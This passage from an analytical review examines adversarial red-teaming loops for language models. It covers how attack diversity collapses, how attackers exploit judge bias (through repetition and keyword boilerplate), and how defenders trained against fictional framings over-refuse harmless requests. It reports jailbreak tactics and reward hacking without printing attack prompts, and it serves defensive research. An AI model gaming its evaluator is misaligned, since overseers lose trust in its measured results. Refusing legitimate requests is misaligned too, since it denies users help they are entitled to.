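| Attacker only | 52.7% |
| Both sides | 54.1% |

The conditional view predicts this order, but the differences are small and each figure comes from a single training run. The test attacker's weights were also fixed, so a new attacker trained against the finished agent might have done better.

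The stored attackers were more useful in a later stage. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two other language models, then trained the defender to imitate the runs in which those models completed the task safely. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 0.2%. Good examples from the two models probably account for much of this drop, but the stored attackers still helped in comparisons that held those models and the amount of data constant. OpenAI also uses a varied population, but of defenders, training GPT-Red against many of them at once.

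### Ranking attackers with a table of all pairings

A developer with a pool of opponents still has to decide which ones deserve the most training. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) chose which to prioritize from a table of results for every attacker against every defender. Their defenders are detectors that look for social media accounts run by state-backed influence campaigns, and their attackers are simulated accounts.

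They first ran ten separate games, which differed in the attacker's starting behaviour and goal. Then they tested all ten attackers against all ten detectors and ranked the attackers by how often the detectors missed them on average. Finally, they froze the attackers and trained a new detector, starting with the attacker that was easiest to detect. They added the next attacker when the detector's misses and false alarms were both low enough, or when a time limit ran out. Among the attackers already added, the detector trained most on those it currently missed most often.

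The table below compares this with other ways of training the detector. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, with 1 being perfect. Tian and Rizoiu trained fresh attackers from three starting points against most of the frozen detectors, and the last column gives the figure for the most successful of the three.

| Training of the detector | F1 on campaigns by unseen actors | Highest miss rate, fresh attackers |
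|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.62 | 81% |
| Loop with one kind of attacker | 0.67 | 64% |
| All ten attackers, hardest first | 0.67 | Not tested |
| All ten attackers, random order | 0.74 | 37% |
| All ten attackers, easiest first | 0.81 | 23% |

The detector trained in the single-attacker loop missed 31% of new attackers of the kind it had trained with and 64% of another kind. This is the overfitting that sceptics predict, and training on all ten attackers reduced it considerably. But the order mattered too, because a detector trained on all ten with the hardest first did no better on unseen attackers than the one from the single-attacker loop.

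This is some of the best evidence for the conditional view, because it includes fresh adaptive attackers and varies the conditions separately. However, those attackers trained for only 100 iterations and began from the same three starting points as the attackers in the ten games. They also chose from a limited set of posting behaviours, which allows far fewer surprises than free text does.

### Regret as a measure of useful difficulty

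A fixed ranking is no help when the attacker is inventing new scenarios during training. Rewarding it for every failure pushes it towards impossible ones, from which the defender learns nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable result in a scenario and the learner's result. Since the best achievable result is usually unknown, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses its result:

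$$\text{regret}(\theta)=U_\theta(\text{second agent})-U_\theta(\text{learner})$$

Here θ is the scenario and U_θ the reward an agent earns in it. With invented success rates, the difference from rewarding failure looks like this:

| Scenario | Second agent succeeds | Learner succeeds | Reward for learner's failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Within reach | 90% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
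| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

If agents also earn more reward for finishing quickly, the second agent scores highest on easy scenarios. The scenario generator then gets the most reward for the easiest scenario that the second agent can solve and the learner can't. Once the learner can solve it, the generator has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested this with an agent that has to find its way through mazes built by another model. When the builder was rewarded only for the agent's failure, it tended to make mazes with no route to the goal. Training populations of such builders and agents didn't help. The longest mazes these agents could solve were about as long as those solved by agents trained on random layouts. So having many opponents isn't enough if nothing keeps the difficulty within the agent's ability. On a hand-designed labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded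 in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose builder was rewarded for their failure and 0% for agents trained on random layouts. On another hard maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

### Where the guarantee stops

PAIRED guarantees that the learner's maximum regret is as small as possible if training reaches a Nash equilibrium and the second agent and the scenario generator are together doing as well as they can against the learner. Dennis and colleagues point out that learning with several agents may not converge, so training may not reach that equilibrium. The equilibrium theorems for language models have the same limitation.

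Low regret doesn't always mean safety either. A second theorem shows that minimising the maximum regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and successes and failures have clearly separate rewards. In the three-attack example, no such policy exists, and the theorem would apply only if a fourth defence stopped all three attacks. Each attack has a defence that stops it, so the lowest achievable success rate for each is 0%, and regret equals the attack success rate. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore one third, the same as for fictitious play.

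In practice, measured regret also depends on the second agent. If an attack beats both agents, its measured regret is zero, so training treats it as impossible to defend against, even though a better defender could stop it. This is a serious problem for language models, because two defenders trained on similar data are likely to have similar weaknesses.

Even exact regret can stall training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays at 1.0 however long it trains. In their example, regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the generator keeps choosing those two and the agent stops improving on the rest. A chatbot faces a similar problem when a harmful and a harmless request have the same wording.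 Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour constant in the situations where regret can't fall further, then repeating the process on the remaining scenarios. Their full guarantee requires going through every scenario, which they acknowledge is infeasible in practice.

Other methods estimate regret without a second agent, and these estimates can be badly wrong. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 scenarios in a robot navigation simulator. One had no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a scenario and rose slightly with the agent's success rate. The other was so noisy that it prioritized solved scenarios along with useful ones. Much of the training therefore went to scenarios the agent had already mastered.

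Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a scenario. The score is highest at 50% and zero for scenarios that the agent always or never solves. It is half the chance that two attempts have different outcomes, which is what makes a group of two informative in GRPO. Their method draws 5,000 random scenarios, runs the agent on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the training scenarios then come from this set and half are random. The method beat the established ones in all four test domains, including in comparisons limited to the scenarios on which each agent did worst.

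The simpler score also has a flaw. It gives no priority to an attack that always works, because p = 0 for the defender, even though that attack may be the most important one to fix. Regret would give it priority if the second agent could handle it.

Both scores also rely on the judge. Suppose the defender handles one scenario perfectly, but the judge wrongly marks 10% of its safe replies as failures. That scenario scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while one that the defender handles only 5% of the time scores about 0.04 under the same judge, so training would favour the solved scenario. Zhang and colleagues avoid some of this noise by using automatic checks on the agent's actions or the final state of its tools. Their defender gets 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 for being hijacked, so it can't do well by refusing to act.

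## Do the attacks keep getting harder and more varied?

A good judge and well-chosen opponents can't make a defender robust if the attacker stops finding new attacks. Optimists expect the attacks to become stronger and more varied as training continues, while sceptics expect the attacker to settle on a few tricks and refine them, as the attackers in the Go loop did.

Strength is easier to measure than variety, because researchers can test each version of the attacker against a model that never changes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a loop that trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. Over 16 rounds, the success rate of its largest attacker rose from 22% to 68% against one fixed model, from 13% to 32% against a second and from 60% to 90% against a third. So attackers in these loops can get stronger. But an attacker could reach 90% with only one kind of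 attack, so these figures don't show whether its attacks also became more varied.

### Variety over 24 iterations

The most detailed measurements of variety are in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, by Chris Tava of Microsoft. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether each attack succeeded. The attacker was trained with GRPO, which rewarded only successful attacks and gave no bonus for novelty.

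Tava compared three runs that began with the same models and random seed. In the first, the co-trained run, the defender trained after every second attacker iteration. In the second, the defender stayed frozen. The third was like the co-trained run but halved the attacker's learning rate, so each update changed the attacker less.

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every iteration. Let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the embeddings of pairs of attacks on request b after iteration u. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, is then

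$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

The untrained attacker has an ADR of 1 by definition. An ADR of 0.5 means attacks on the same request are, on average, half as far apart as before training. ADR only compares attacks on the same request, so an attacker can't score well just by using one tactic on many subjects.

The success rates below are for attacks on the untrained defender, so they are comparable across runs:

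| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success rate at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success rate at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Training the defender alongside the attacker delayed the loss of variety in the attacks but did not prevent it. At iteration 7, the co-trained attacker's ADR had risen to 1.14 and was still far above that of the attacker with a frozen opponent. By iteration 24 the gap had almost closed, and in a second set of attacks from that iteration the co-trained attacker had the lower ADR (0.516, compared with 0.562). The attacks became much more effective as they became less varied.

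Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, but partly because that attacker had learned less. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.87 in the co-trained run, 0.71 at half the learning rate and 0.64 with the frozen defender. Only a few checkpoints fell in that range, but they suggest that co-training helped preserve variety while the attacker was moderately successful. At success rates of 70% and above, the co-trained and frozen-defender runs had similar ADRs, 0.55 and 0.51.

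Each condition had only one run, so the size of the delay is especially uncertain. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. Tava's earlier study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used the same co-training setup with three other seeds. ADR in those runs first fell below 0.75 at iterations 12, 10 and 11, compared with iteration 10 in the frozen-defender run. The six-iteration delay may therefore be due to chance in one co-trained run, although all four co-trained runs still had clearly higher ADR than the frozen one at iteration 12.

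The evidence for the narrowing itself is stronger, since the three earlier runs ended with an ADR of 0.61 to 0.63. Some of the narrowing is due to length, because attacks grew longer during training and the embedding model places longer attacks closer together. Adjusting for length raises the final ADR in the newer study to 0.68 for the co-trained attacker, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 at half the learning rate. The adjustment removes about half of the apparent loss in the last case but much less in the others.

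Other measures of variety could easily have missed the change. The share of three-word sequences common to attacks on the same request barely changed, so a novelty bonus based on word overlap would probably have had little effect. Counting broad categories of attack can also mislead. Across the three earlier runs, the share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three. But in one of those runs, the mix of categories became more even while attacks within each category became more alike.

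### How a small advantage takes over

Tava's proposed explanation is that the reward makes successful attacks more common, and because these are less varied than the rest, the next batch starts out less varied too. Successful attacks were less varied from the first iteration onwards. In the three new runs, the average distance between them was 70% to 93% of the distance between all attacks on the same requests. Some kinds of attack also kept an advantage from one iteration to the next. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded.

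A simplified model shows how far a modest advantage can go. Suppose the attacker has two tactics, with success rates s₁ = 60% and s₂ = 50%, and uses the better one in a share pₙ of its attacks after n updates. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward is about 0.5 here, so the average GRPO advantage of the two tactics differs by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If each update shifts the odds in proportion to that difference, then

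$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}}=\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\,\exp\left(\eta\,\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

where η is the strength of an update. With η = 1 and a starting share of 10%:

| Updates | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the better tactic | 10% | 27% | 55% | 80% | 93% |

The other tactic has nearly vanished, although it still works half the time. Something similar happened in the co-trained run. The most common four-word opening made up at most 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 but 83% to 88% in the last four. In the last six iterations, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, but attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time. This is bad for the defender because it stops training on attacks it would often fail to resist.

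In the co-trained run, the defender never learned to block the attacker's dominant tactic. Over the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against the current defender. Each defender update was small, with at most 96 pairs of example answers and about 12 optimisation steps. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker narrows its tactics while its attacks keep succeeding, but a defender with more training might have forced it to change them.

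The evidence for the proposed cause is also only correlational. Tava did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, or measure whether particular attacks became more likely after they succeeded. In the three earlier runs, a category's over-representation among successful attacks poorly predicted its growth in the next iteration. A single classifier labelled attacks as successful, with no human check, so the favoured attacks may have been the ones that best fooled it.

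### More successes, less harm

Narrowing would matter less if the remaining attacks kept getting harder to resist. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a defender based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, in a three-round loop. The attacker started without jailbreak templates and had to discover its own approaches. After each attacker phase, the defender trained on the attacks that had worked.

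They counted an attack as successful if the defender didn't refuse, then rated the reply from 1 to 5 for convincingness c and for specificity s. The harm score combines these into a number from 0 to 1:

$$\text{harm}=(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The figures below are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests, and the last column divides the harm score by the attack success rate:

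| Round | Attack success rate | Convincingness | Specificity | Harm score | Harm per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 4.79 | 4.60 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.83 | 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.38 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The attacker's success rate rose in every round as its attacks got better at avoiding refusals. But the replies they drew became much less useful to someone with harmful intentions, and the overall harm score fell by more than half, so the attacks didn't get harder in any practical sense.

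Markasserithodi and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacker could no longer both get past the defender and achieve its original goal. The defender could have contributed by learning to give vague answers instead of detailed ones. Both models changed between rounds, so the figures can't separate the effect of a weaker attacker from that of a stronger defender. Running all three attackers against every version of the defender, as Tseng and colleagues did for Go, would separate them.

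The defender kept improving anyway. Its average harm score against five attack methods not used in the loop was 0.479 before training, then 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the three rounds. The score fell by 43% in the first round, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. So a defender can improve by training on attacks that elicit little harm, at least for a couple of rounds. This gives some support to the optimists' conclusion, though not to their explanation of how the loop works.

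The CHASE attacker's narrow range of attacks probably led the defender to refuse many harmless requests. The attacker had converged on fictional framings, and the defender learned to treat fiction in general as a sign of harm. After the first round, the defender answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. It answered 96% of those about the privacy of public figures, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those set in a safe context such as a game. If the attacker had used many framings for harmful requests, a fictional framing would have been a less reliable sign of harm.

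### What novelty bonuses changed

Nothing in Tava's experiments rewarded variety, so the obvious remedy is to add a bonus for novel attacks. Such bonuses make attacks more varied by the measures researchers use, but the improvement is often small or superficial.

Beutel and colleagues tested the parts of their 2024 method separately on a jailbreaking task, with one run per configuration. Rewarding the attacker for staying close to an example written for each goal made the attacks considerably more varied, while a separate set of automatically written rules for judging success did not. Letting the attacker make several attempts, with a reward for differing from its earlier ones, increased variety further, but slightly fewer attacks succeeded.

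Entropy bonuses, which reward unpredictable wording, have done less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical attackers against GPT-4.1 and sampled eight attacks per request. The first had no protection against narrowing, the second had an entropy bonus, and the third used on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, which rebalances the updates to keep entropy roughly constant.

| Method | Final entropy | Word overlap (lower is more varied) | Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | Attack success rate |
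|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 83.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 73.4% |
| Entropy-flow optimisation | 1.17 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 83.8% |

The entropy bonus lowered success by about ten percentage points and modestly increased variety, mostly in surface framing. Entropy-flow optimisation did not change the dominant approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful bonus would have to compare strategies, which neither method does.

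Tan and colleagues used a penalty closer to Hong and colleagues' 2024 design, based on word overlap and similarity of meaning. It compares each new attack with earlier successful ones and grows faster than the similarity x itself:

$$\text{penalty}(x)=e^{kx}-1,\qquad k=\ln(11/6)$$

A similarity of 0.5 costs about 0.35, and a perfect copy costs 0.83. They trained attackers with and without this penalty, and with and without the other two models training alongside. The diversity score is 1 minus the average of the two similarity measures over 1,000 attacks:

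| Loop | Penalty | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The loop preserved far more variety than the penalty did, even though the diversity score should favour the penalty, which trains attackers on the same two measures. Variety also seems to have helped the attacks work against more models. The least varied attacker succeeded almost every time against the weaker model and almost never against the stronger one, although even the best attacker succeeded only 6.6% of the time against the stronger model.

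This result may be compatible with Tava's, although the two appear to conflict. Tan and colleagues measured variety only in the fourth round of training. In Tava's experiment, co-training also showed a large benefit at iteration 12, but most of it had disappeared by iteration 24. Tan and colleagues also used a different setup, giving the attacker examples of nine rewriting techniques and having it attack several models at once. Using several targets may itself help keep attacks varied, since Wallace and colleagues found in early experiments for GPT-Red that attackers facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

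These experiments don't show whether a bonus makes the defender any better, which is the more important question for a developer. Beutel and colleagues studied only attackers, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues in their entropy comparison. Tan and colleagues did train defenders, but measured the penalty's effect only on the attacker. A direct test would be to train two defenders in otherwise identical loops, one with the bonus and one without, and then test both against the same attack methods from outside the loops.

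Some indirect evidence suggests that more varied attacks in training would help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that co-training reduced the success rate of attacks on their defender from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. They suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weaker result on DAN, though they didn't test this.

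Markasserithodi and colleagues came closer to a test by changing only the attacks that the defender trained on. The average harm score across the five outside methods fell by 29% when the defender trained on attacks from PAIR, an automated method that rewrites a prompt in response to refusals, and by 43% when it trained on attacks from the researchers' own attacker. Training on PAIR's attacks reduced harm from PAIR itself by 72% and 87% on the two sets of requests, but hardly helped against a method based on persuasion. The source of the attacks clearly matters, but CHASE used no novelty bonus and the researchers didn't measure how varied either set of attacks was. The larger drop could also have come from attacks that happened to resemble the test methods more closely.

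### Attackers that fool the judge

A rising success rate is evidence of stronger attacks only if the judge is right about what succeeded. This gets harder as the defender improves. Suppose the judge recognises every real success but also wrongly counts a fraction f of failures as successes. If the real success rate is s, the share of rewarded attacks that actually failed is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{s+f(1-s)}$$

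With f = 2%, this gives:

| Real success rate | Share of rewarded attacks that failed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

As the defender gets stronger, attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful go from earning almost none of the attacker's reward to earning most of it, and the attacker learns to produce more of them. The measured success rate then rises again, just as it would if the attacker had found a new weakness, and the defender trains to fix failures that never happened.

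Attackers have found this kind of shortcut in practice. Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker of theirs that could choose both the text the target was supposed to produce and the prompt around it. It learned that heavy repetition made the target more likely to echo the text, which raised its score without actually hijacking the target. They advise researchers to match the score closely to real-world success and to read the attacks instead of relying on one automated number.

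When a reward has several parts, an attacker can neglect the difficult ones. Beutel and colleagues averaged the scores from two judges of success in their jailbreaking task, so a high score from one could make up for a low score from the other, and the attacker mostly learned to satisfy one judge. *Auto-RT* (2025) argues that the problem is worse when successes are rare, because the attacker then gets little guidance from the main reward and drifts towards satisfying the other terms. Successes become rare when a defender becomes very robust.

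Developers respond by adding checks for each shortcut they find. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a superficial change such as a translation, because the reply gives the user nothing new. They also reject attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the prompt-quality reward to zero when the formatting suggests that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself instead of writing an attack. They also give the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because this could confuse the judge.

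Checking the judge against human opinion helps, but the result may not hold for the attacks that training produces. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared one of their judges with three annotators on 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.84. Those examples included ordinary model replies, replies written by people and synthetic successes. A trained attacker searches for inputs the judge gets wrong, so the judge is probably less accurate late in training than on such a sample.

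*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes something similar in software agents that improve their own prompts. The program that rewrote the prompts exploited a judge's bias toward certain keywords by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The paper also reports that a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers had used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

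Tan and colleagues try to keep up by training the judge as well. In each round it learns from new exchanges between the attacker and the defender, which a group of other models has labelled by majority vote. The judge has to tell apart harmful replies, plain refusals and helpful safe answers. During training, the smallest judge's accuracy at this rose from 48% to 56%, the middle-sized one's from 55% to 64%, and the largest one's from 97% to 98%. The two smaller judges were still wrong in over a third of the test cases. Retraining also can't correct mistakes that most of the labelling models share, and Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify such errors from one round to the next.

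## Does training both sides together beat training against a fixed attacker?

An escalation loop must improve the defender enough to justify the extra work, especially if the attacker's range of attacks narrows and the judge makes mistakes. A developer could instead freeze an attacker, have it write a large set of attacks, and train only the defender. This is simpler, and the defender doesn't have to adapt to a changing attacker. Optimists about escalation expect this method to produce a weaker defender. Liu and colleagues argue that freezing either side prevents training from reaching the equilibrium their safety theorem depends on.

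A fair comparison would train the same defender twice, with the same judge, data and compute, and change only whether the attacker keeps learning. The fixed attacker would also have to be good. Otherwise, training both sides together may win only because its attacks are better, not because they escalate. The published comparisons fall short mainly on the quality of the fixed attacker. Self-RedTeam's comparison appears to have no attacker at all on the fixed side. AdvGame's fixed attacker was never trained to attack, and MAGIC's learned from worked examples but never trained against a defender.

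### Where Self-RedTeam's percentages come from

The first version of the Self-RedTeam paper reported that co-training made attacks 21.8% more diverse and improved safety on WildJailbreak by 65.5%. WildJailbreak is a large dataset of harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some rewritten by a language model to look like jailbreaks.

The diversity figure compares two attackers, one that Liu and colleagues trained alongside the defender and one they trained against a frozen defender. It measures how much each attacker's attacks differed from one another in meaning. The co-trained attacker's attacks were more diverse, with a gap of 17.8% in the 2026 version of the paper. Much of that gap probably reflects a loss of diversity in the other attacker, because the co-trained attacker's attacks were only 4.1% more diverse than the untrained model's.

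Sorting the attacks by tactic gives a clearer picture. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned about 250 attacks from each attacker to 35 known tactics. If p_i is the share of attacks that use tactic i, the effective number of tactics is

$$2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

which equals n for an attacker that uses n tactics equally often. It was 4.6 for the co-trained attacker and 1.9 for the other, which used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. TriPlay-RL's attackers also stayed far more varied inside the loop than outside it. Co-training does seem to keep attacks varied for a while, though Self-RedTeam's runs lasted only 200 steps.

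The 65.5% figure is about defenders, and it comes from the most favourable pairing in the paper. It matches the results for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training stripped out:

| Training | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain requests | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Plain requests and chat examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
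| Self-play and chat examples | 24.0% | 80.6% |

The fall in attack success rate from 69.5% to 24.0% is a relative improvement of 65.5%, but the second defender added both self-play and training on 30,000 ordinary chat examples meant to preserve its conversational ability. Self-play lowers the attack success rate by 44% when both defenders train on chat examples, and by 23% when neither does. The 24.0% is an average over eight checkpoints, with a spread of about 8 points either way.

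The rows for plain requests give the results of what the paper calls training against static attacks. In the self-play runs, the attacker rewrites half of the requests to disguise them and the defender gets the other half unchanged, while in the comparison runs the defender appears to get all of them unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that training on disguised requests helps a defender handle them, but a fixed attacker could also have supplied those requests.

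Some of the improvement also comes from refusing more. A simple way to allow for this is to average the share of attacks resisted and the share C of disguised harmless requests answered:

$$\text{balanced score}=\frac{(1-\text{ASR})+C}{2}$$

A defender that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that answers everything. Weighting the two errors equally is arbitrary, but it shows the trade-off. The next table applies the score to all five models in the paper, with chat examples on both sides. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from Alibaba.

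| Defender | WildJailbreak ASR, plain requests | WildJailbreak ASR, self-play | Balanced score, plain requests | Balanced score, self-play | DAN ASR, plain requests | DAN ASR, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 66.5% | 71.4% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 71.3% | 74.5% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 74.2% | 79.9% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
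| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 84.1% | 86.1% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 43.2% | 24.0% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Self-play raised the balanced score by 2 to 6 points for every model, but on the DAN jailbreaks it made no real difference to the four ordinary models. A likely reason is that WildJailbreak resembles the training. A language model created its attacks by rewriting plain requests, and Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites plain requests from the same dataset during training.

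### Freezing an actual attacker

Paulus and colleagues did include an attacker in their fixed arm. It learned to produce attacks in the right format but got no reward for succeeding. They trained Qwen2.5 7B as the defender, and also tried removing two other parts of AdvGame:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
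| Attacker gets no reward for success | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The defender trained with the unrewarded attacker made 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Training the attacker too nearly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by about a third. Of the three parts, training the attacker made the smallest difference on every benchmark, behind the type of judge and the averaging.

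The paper gives one figure per version, so chance may account for part of the gap. In a similar experiment on the same 7B model, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak and 5.8 on DAN. If AdvGame's runs vary as much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with observed gaps of 8.1 points on WildJailbreak and 4.7 on DAN.

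MAGIC's frozen attacker, which learned from worked examples, is the best in these studies. Wen and colleagues compared training against it with full co-training, again on Qwen2.5 7B. The balanced score in the table combines the two WildJailbreak columns. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | Disguised harmless requests answered | Balanced score | XSTest requests answered |
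|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 64.6% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 68.5% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 81.2% |
| Full co-training | 19.8% | 96.8% | 88.5% | 94.5% |

Training against the frozen attacker produced the safer defender, and the two balanced scores are almost equal. The co-trained defender was more useful. It answered more harmless requests on both benchmarks, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, was 33.2%, compared with 23.5% for the other defender. This is a real benefit, but it is not the robustness that optimists claim for escalation.

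The game's design may explain this. As MAGIC's attacker gets better at making harmless requests look dangerous, the defender gets harder practice at recognising them as harmless. Once the attacker is frozen, neither its harmful nor its harmless requests get harder to classify.

The defender that trained on plain requests shows how much the results depend on other details. It resisted most disguised attacks by refusing about half of all disguised requests, including harmless ones. Self-RedTeam's equivalent run on the same model, without chat examples, answered 98.5% of disguised harmless requests but failed on 59.4% of disguised attacks. The papers use different judges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

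Neither paper tried an attacker that was trained against the original defender and then frozen. Bullwinkel and colleagues could test this with AdvGRPO, which already trains the attacker alone before co-training begins. They could freeze the attacker at that point, train a second defender against it for the same number of steps, and compare that defender with the co-trained one. In their ablation, both sides kept training in every version.

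### Does a stronger attacker make a stronger defender?

If attack quality matters more than escalation, a more capable attacker should help. Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained Qwen2.5 7B against attackers of two sizes. WildGuardTest is another set of harmful requests.

| Attacker | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Disguised harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
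| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

On all four benchmarks, attacks succeeded less often against the defender trained with the larger attacker. The differences on DAN and WildGuardTest are smaller than the variation between seeds, but those on HarmBench and WildJailbreak are probably real. This defender also refused more of the disguised harmless requests, by 7 percentage points, so its balanced score on WildJailbreak was only about 2 points higher, at 84% compared with 82%.

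This is the opposite of what happened in MAGIC, where training the attacker further made the defender refuse less. In AdvGRPO, the defender receives harmless requests undisguised, so a stronger attacker makes only the harmful requests more deceptive. The defender can therefore learn to treat disguise as a sign that a request is harmful.

The ablation over three seeds supports the same conclusion about attacker quality. Each version below trained for 300 steps, and the figures are mean attack success rates with standard deviations.

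| Version of AdvGRPO | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |
| Sides switch after every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |
| No earlier training for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |

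Removing the attacker's earlier training gave the highest average on every benchmark. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the increases on WildJailbreak and DAN sharp, but with three seeds they are hard to tell from chance. The 10-point rise on WildJailbreak is about as large as its standard error. The clearer change is that, without the earlier training or the separate normalisation, results on WildJailbreak varied about three times as much from seed to seed. A developer who trained only once could therefore easily end up with a poor defender.

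### Comparing the systems with each other

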